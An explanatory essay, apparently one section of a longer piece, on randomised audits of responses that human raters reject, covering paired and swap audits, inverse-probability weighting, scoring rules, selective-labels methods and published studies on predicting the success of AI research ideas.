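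Developers could also show totals instead of single cases. For the guesser in the earlier example of 100 pairs, the useful total is 10 correct picks in the 20 pairs where only one patch worked, rather than 80 working patches out of 100. Where failures differ in seriousness, the total should measure overall harm, which would reveal the problem with the patch without a backup. With totals, she also wouldn't have to update an estimate in her head, which is where the bias towards her own choices comes in. But people can ignore even good statistics, as Kahneman and his fellow army assessors did when they learned how poor their predictions were.

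Finally, somebody other than the chooser could read the results. Chambon's forced choices are the best evidence for this, though participants were learning about symbols, not reviewing a colleague's work. This person should see totals, or judge the responses before learning how they turned out, because outsiders can have outcome bias too, as the supervisors did. Van Sassen and colleagues consider it impractical to hide outcomes from supervisors in everyday medicine, and they think bad outcomes prompt useful criticism. But a developer can hide a result until the second person has given a verdict, then reveal it for discussion. The original rater should join that discussion so that she can learn from the result too.

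## How would randomised audits of rejected responses work?

A developer can find out how rejected responses would have turned out by using some of them, but they have to be chosen at random. If the programmer picks them, she will probably go back to the patches she had doubts about deleting, and those may do better than the rest.

In a paired audit, somebody carries out both responses from a comparison and compares the results. In a swap audit, the rejected response replaces the chosen one in a small random share of cases.

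### Running both patches

Paired audits suit code, because a developer can copy a program and put a different patch in each copy:

1. The programmer reads both patches, picks one and records how sure she is.
2. Her tool makes a random draw that selects, say, one pair in 50. The draw comes after her choice, so she can't take extra care over the pairs that somebody will check.
3. She merges the patch she chose. If the draw selected this pair, the tool also installs the rejected patch in a test copy of the program and gives that copy the same input as the real one for a few weeks.
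4. A colleague records whether each patch worked.

In the earlier example of 100 pairs, exactly one patch would work in 20 of them. Two hundred audits would therefore turn up about 40 decisive pairs. If she got 20 of the 40 right, her preference accuracy would be 50%, give or take about 15 percentage points. (This is a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the standard error, as are the other margins below.) With *n* audits, a share *d* of decisive pairs and an accuracy of *a*, the margin is roughly

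$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n\,d}}$$

Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 1,900 audits. Harder work needs fewer audits because more of the pairs are decisive, meaning that exactly one patch works. If half of the pairs are decisive, 200 audits give a margin of 10 points. Very good raters are also easier to recognise than guessers, since a rater who made 40 correct picks out of 40 would almost certainly be more than 90% accurate.

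The same audits can test her confidence. If she said she was 80% sure, on average, in the 40 decisive pairs and got 24 of them (60%) right, the 20-point gap would be larger than the margin of error. But 200 audits couldn't show whether she is overconfident only when she feels very sure. If she used five levels of confidence equally often, there would be eight decisive pairs at each level, with a margin of error of up to 35 points.

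Paired audits don't work for advice on how to ask for a raise, because an employee can't ask the same boss for the same raise twice under the same conditions.

### Using the rejected patch instead

A swap audit needs only one result from each case. Suppose a company's programmers make 10,000 choices between patches. Their tool merges the chosen patch in 98% of cases and the rejected one in a random 2%, which is 200 swaps. The company then compares the success rates of the two groups. For the raters in the 100-pair example, the averages would be:

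| Rater | Chosen patches that work | Swapped-in patches that work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right in decisive pairs | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Guesses | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Always wrong in decisive pairs | 70% | 90% | −20 points |

The margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, almost all of it due to the small number of swaps. This is enough to tell a perfect rater from a guesser, but not a guesser from someone who gets 60% of decisive pairs right, because that person's gap is only 4 points.

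In general the gap is *d*(2*a* − 1), so a swap audit can't separate accuracy from the share of decisive pairs. A gap of 10 points could come from raters who are right 75% of the time when 20 pairs in 100 are decisive, or from perfect raters when only 10 are. The company can still average the two success rates to get the base rate, which the programmer lacked when she had only her own record. It can also halve the gap to find how much people's choices improve on picking at random.

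Swaps do the most harm when raters are good. With perfect raters, 200 swaps lose about 40 working patches out of 10,000. With raters who guess, they lose none, and with raters who are always wrong, they gain 40. Similarly, the waiter who tests his ability to spot good tippers loses the most when he is good at it.

Few programmers will ever make 10,000 choices, so swap audits mostly measure groups. The audits also depend on people treating a swapped patch like any other. If a programmer repairs it less carefully because she didn't want it, the gap in outcomes will exaggerate her skill at choosing.

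### Counting some audits more than others

After a patch fails, it is natural to wonder whether the other one would have worked. But if the programmer followed up only her failures, every decisive pair she found would be one she got wrong, and her accuracy would appear to be zero. She can look at failures more often than successes as long as she corrects for it. Suppose she is guessing and has judged 1,000 pairs:

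| Result of merged patch | Pairs | Chance of an audit | Decisive pairs found | Weight | Estimated decisive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 200 | 50% | 50, all wrong picks | 2 | 100 |
| Worked | 800 | 10% | 10, all right picks | 10 | 100 |

Inverse-probability weighting counts each audited pair in proportion to one divided by its chance of being audited, because the pair also represents similar pairs that nobody audited. Without the weights, the rater seems to have got 10 of 60 decisive pairs right, or 17%. With them, the estimate is 100 of 200, or 50%, which is correct.

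In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how Stripe, an online payments company, uses the method on its own decisions. Stripe's fraud model gives every payment a risk score and blocks those above a cutoff. Nobody can dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe couldn't observe whether the payments it blocked would have been disputed. To find out, it began letting a small random share of them through.

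Manapat explains the arithmetic with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the cutoff, and Stripe lets 5% of these through. If 4,000 of those 5,000 payments are fraudulent, each one stands for 20, so the model identifies about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below the cutoff and get through. The model therefore catches about 89% of fraud, which Stripe couldn't have worked out from the payments it normally allowed.

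Letting through a flat 5% of blocked payments wastes money on ones that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe's improved version lets through more payments just above the cutoff, where the model is least sure, and hardly any with the highest fraud scores. But a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being let through has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's estimates jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring.

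Another reason to audit choices that look certain is that overconfident mistakes are mostly in pairs where the rater felt sure. An audit that concentrates on her doubtful choices will find few of these mistakes.

Manapat also warns that the cases must be independent. A thief may try the same card ten times, so the whole checkout session should count as one case. Likewise, ten patches that one agent wrote for the same file probably shouldn't count as ten audits.

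### Why every option needs some chance of being used

Developers could also pay raters for accurate predictions, but this only works if every option has some chance of being tried. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) studied how to pay experts whose predictions determine which option is tried, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

A scoring rule pays for a forecast according to what happens. It is "strictly proper" if people expect to earn most by reporting exactly what they believe, and less by reporting anything else. One example is the quadratic score. If *p*(ω) is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, the score is

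$$2p(\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} p(\omega')^2$$

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. This rule rewards honesty about tomorrow's weather, but it can fail when the forecast influences which result people see.

In Chen and colleagues' example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays her for how much she improves the forecast for the option it tries. If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company picks solar, so her claim about wind is never tested and she can expect a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

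Chen and colleagues prove that a market for such forecasts can be strictly proper only if every option has a chance above zero of being used, whatever the experts predict. If an option had no chance of being used, two experts who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payment for any given report. The same report would then be best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

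The remedy is again inverse-probability weighting. If a tool swaps 2% of choices, it tests a forecast about the rejected patch in only one of every 50 cases, but it counts that forecast's score 50 times. On average, the programmer earns what she would have earned if the tool had tested both patches every time. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know won't be graded. To grade fairly, the assistant has to give every question some chance of being graded and give more weight to the less likely ones.

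The chance can be as small as the decision maker likes, though very small chances make the payments erratic. Chen and colleagues also show that a company can avoid randomising if it asks one expert for a recommendation instead of predictions. For instance, paying the programmer a bonus whenever the merged patch works gives her a reason to name the patch she thinks is better. But the company can't tell from the bonus whether she can pick the better patch, because with good agents she would collect it 80% of the time even by guessing.

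*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests the alternative of scoring experts on a proxy for the consequences that people can observe for every option. The programmer could predict which patches will pass a set of tests, and the tool could run the tests on both patches. Her score would be meaningful only to the extent that the tests reflect the patches' consequences.

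### Learning from people who choose differently

Some developers won't be able to randomise, and many already have records from people who chose freely. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem with such records in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known results aren't a random sample.

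Their substitute for an audit, which they call "contraction", uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 70 of another 100 and 12 fail to appear. To test an algorithm, a researcher can have it pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If 10 of those 20 failed to appear, the algorithm would have released 70 people with 8 failures, compared with the strict judge's 12. The researcher knows whether each of the 90 appeared because the lenient judge released them all. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that the comparison relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random.

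Raters who must pick one of two responses can differ in which kind of response they favour, though not in how lenient they are. Suppose every pair contains a small fix and a rewrite, and a tool assigns thousands of pairs to two raters at random. One rater merges the small fix in 90% of her pairs, and in 72% of all her pairs she merges a small fix that works. Nobody knows whether the small fixes in the other 10% would have worked, so the success rate for small fixes is between 72% and 82%. The other rater merges the rewrite in 90% of her pairs, and in 54% of all her pairs it works, so the success rate for rewrites is between 54% and 64%. Small fixes therefore work at least 8 percentage points more often, and nobody had to use a response they thought worse. This method fails if every rater dislikes small fixes.

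*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes another method, which assumes that a case would have turned out badly if several decision makers consistently rejected it. This would be a poor way to check raters because it fills in the missing results with what the raters expected, much as people did when they judged companies, and would count a shared prejudice as a fact.

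D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains what such records can show about an AI judge. D'Amour once worked with data on small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a loan officer approved, the records showed whether the borrower repaid. When it would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment outcome to record. All the uncertainty about the AI system comes from this second group.

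The same reasoning applies to pairs of patches. Suppose the programmer has judged 100 pairs and an AI judge agrees with her on 85 of them. In those 85 pairs, 70 of the merged patches worked. The AI judge's picks across all 100 pairs would therefore have succeeded between 70 and 85 times. A developer who wants to know whether the AI judge chooses better than the programmer needs to follow up only the 15 patches that it preferred and she deleted.

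Inverse-probability weighting requires knowing how likely each response was to be selected. With a random draw, the developer knows these chances because the developer set them. With old records, the developer would have to estimate them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains why this is hard to justify when predicting whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. Whether doctors see the outcome depends on the same judgments that the researchers want to improve, and perhaps on things the doctors noticed at the bedside but didn't record. A programmer's reasons for deleting a patch may be just as hard to recover. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gets exact answers only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for the selection and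 that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

### Researchers who carried out ideas at random

No AI laboratory appears to have published a randomised audit of the responses its raters rejected, though companies may run such audits privately. The closest published example concerns research ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas about language models. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from people.

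Each researcher named preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written it. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10:

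| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI system's ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 ideas in total, that final difference could have been due to chance. Reviewers who had seen only the ideas often assumed that the method would work. Once reviewers could see the results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

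A laboratory that trusted the first scores and carried out only the AI system's ideas would have found them disappointing. It might well have concluded that research ideas usually disappoint, and that the human ones would have done even worse. Random assignment prevented this mistake because the less popular ideas were carried out too. It also showed that the first scores mostly predicted the later ones poorly. Among the AI system's ideas, those that had excited reviewers most at first tended to excite them less afterwards.

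The study differs from an audit of rejected responses in several ways. No rater had chosen between two ideas, so there was no preference to prove right or wrong. Si and colleagues recruited reviewers separately for the finished projects and compared average scores, so they didn't test whether anyone learned from the results. The scores given to the finished projects are also still opinions, though better informed ones.

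The study also shows how hard it is to follow up a random sample. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish. Only one of them stopped because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. If people had often given up on bad ideas, the remaining ones would have made the sample look better than it was. The researchers also had to replace the human evaluation that the AI system had proposed with an automatic one in six experiments, but leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

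### Experts who chose between two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, came closer to a paired audit. They collected pairs of ideas from published papers that had tested both, and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five experts on language models judged 45 difficult pairs, five experts to a pair, and spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

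The majority's pick was right in only 48.9% of pairs. Taking the best expert on each topic raised this to 60%, a generous estimate because the researchers used the same answers to identify the best experts. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but this is weak evidence of shared knowledge because five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the experts may have been somewhat better than chance. They might also do better on easier pairs.

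Published pairs also aren't a random sample of the choices researchers face. Papers usually report a new method that beat older ones, and many failures are never published. Wen and colleagues also left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A randomised audit would draw from all the pairs that raters judged.

### Objections to randomised audits

In the example of 10,000 choices, the expected loss from swapping in patches that the programmer rejected is at most 40 working patches, but one of the swapped patches might delete customers' data. The programmer could veto swaps that she considers dangerous. Vetoed patches would then never be used, so the swap audit couldn't show whether her vetoes were justified. If the patches can be run in a test copy with no real customers, a paired audit could safely cover the vetoed ones.

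Both kinds of audit can miss rare disasters. In the earlier example, a patch skips its backup and destroys something important once in 100 runs, and 200 audits of one run each would have a 13% chance of missing the disaster. If it happened once in 1,000 runs, that chance would be 82%, and a developer would need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can look for disasters more efficiently by giving patches unusual or hostile inputs in a test copy, but that would not tell them how often the disasters happen in normal use.

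The cost of following up a rejected response depends mainly on who has to do the work. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review, or roughly $2,900 per idea before computing costs. At that price, following up 200 rejected ideas would cost over half a million dollars. Running a second copy of a program is usually far cheaper. Research ideas are also getting cheaper to test, because AI systems can now carry out some of them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that an automated system executed over 90% of the ideas that two Claude 4.5 models proposed for one task, which was to train a language model from scratch.

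Some results take a long time to arrive. Stripe waits 60 days for cardholders to dispute a payment before it uses the results for training. If an audit of coding agents takes two months, people may have moved on to newer agents by the time it ends, making the success rates out of date. The results may still be useful for checking the raters, who will probably bring many of the same habits to the next agent.

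Consent matters most for swap audits. If a programmer picks one patch and gets the other without being told, the developer is deceiving her much as Wu deceived participants whose choices were swapped. Their study was short, but she may have to keep the patch for years. A developer could ask her in advance to accept a small share of swaps, tell her about each one after collecting the results, and let her switch back at any time. She may notice the swap anyway, since she has read both patches. The people who use her program haven't agreed to the swaps, which is another reason to prefer test copies when the response could harm them.

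Volunteers may also choose differently from people who refuse, so an audit of volunteers might not describe everyone. Si and colleagues' study avoided most of these difficulties. The researchers who took part knew they were carrying out somebody else's idea, they were paid for it, and Stanford's ethics board had approved the study.

### Who should see the results

Audits could inform the raters, the reward model's trainers, or both. Trainers need fewer audits because they can pool results across raters. Two hundred paired audits spread over 40 raters would measure the group's average accuracy to within about 15 percentage points, but measuring each rater's accuracy that precisely would take 8,000. Pooled audits can also expose a mistake that all the raters share, which they can't find by comparing their judgments with each other. If raters pick the wrong patch in most decisive pairs where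 the wrong patch has the more confident explanation, the developer can rewrite the guidelines or stop relying on preferences for such pairs.

Trainers can also use the results in place of the raters' preferences, and there is good evidence that models learn from them. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from about 52% to 77%, and the trained system got 64.4% right on the 45 pairs that the experts judged. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1% accuracy for a much smaller trained model on a separate set of pairs. GPT-5, without such training, got 61.1% on those pairs. The training data for these models showed which of two options had done better for thousands of pairs, which is far more full feedback than any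 rater gets.

Training on results has drawbacks too. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model according to how well its research ideas worked when an automated system carried them out. The average idea improved but the best ones didn't, because the model settled on simple ideas. A coding agent that also settled on simple ideas would offer pairs of very similar patches. Few pairs would be decisive, so auditors would later learn less about the people choosing between them.

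If only the trainers see the audit results, raters will go on making the same mistakes in new comparisons. It is less clear whether seeing the results would help them, since Wen and colleagues didn't show the experts how the ideas had turned out and then test them again. A developer could run that test by showing raters their audit totals and then having them judge audited pairs whose results they haven't seen. Keeping some pairs back for this would let the developer find out whether raters now choose better or have only become more confident.
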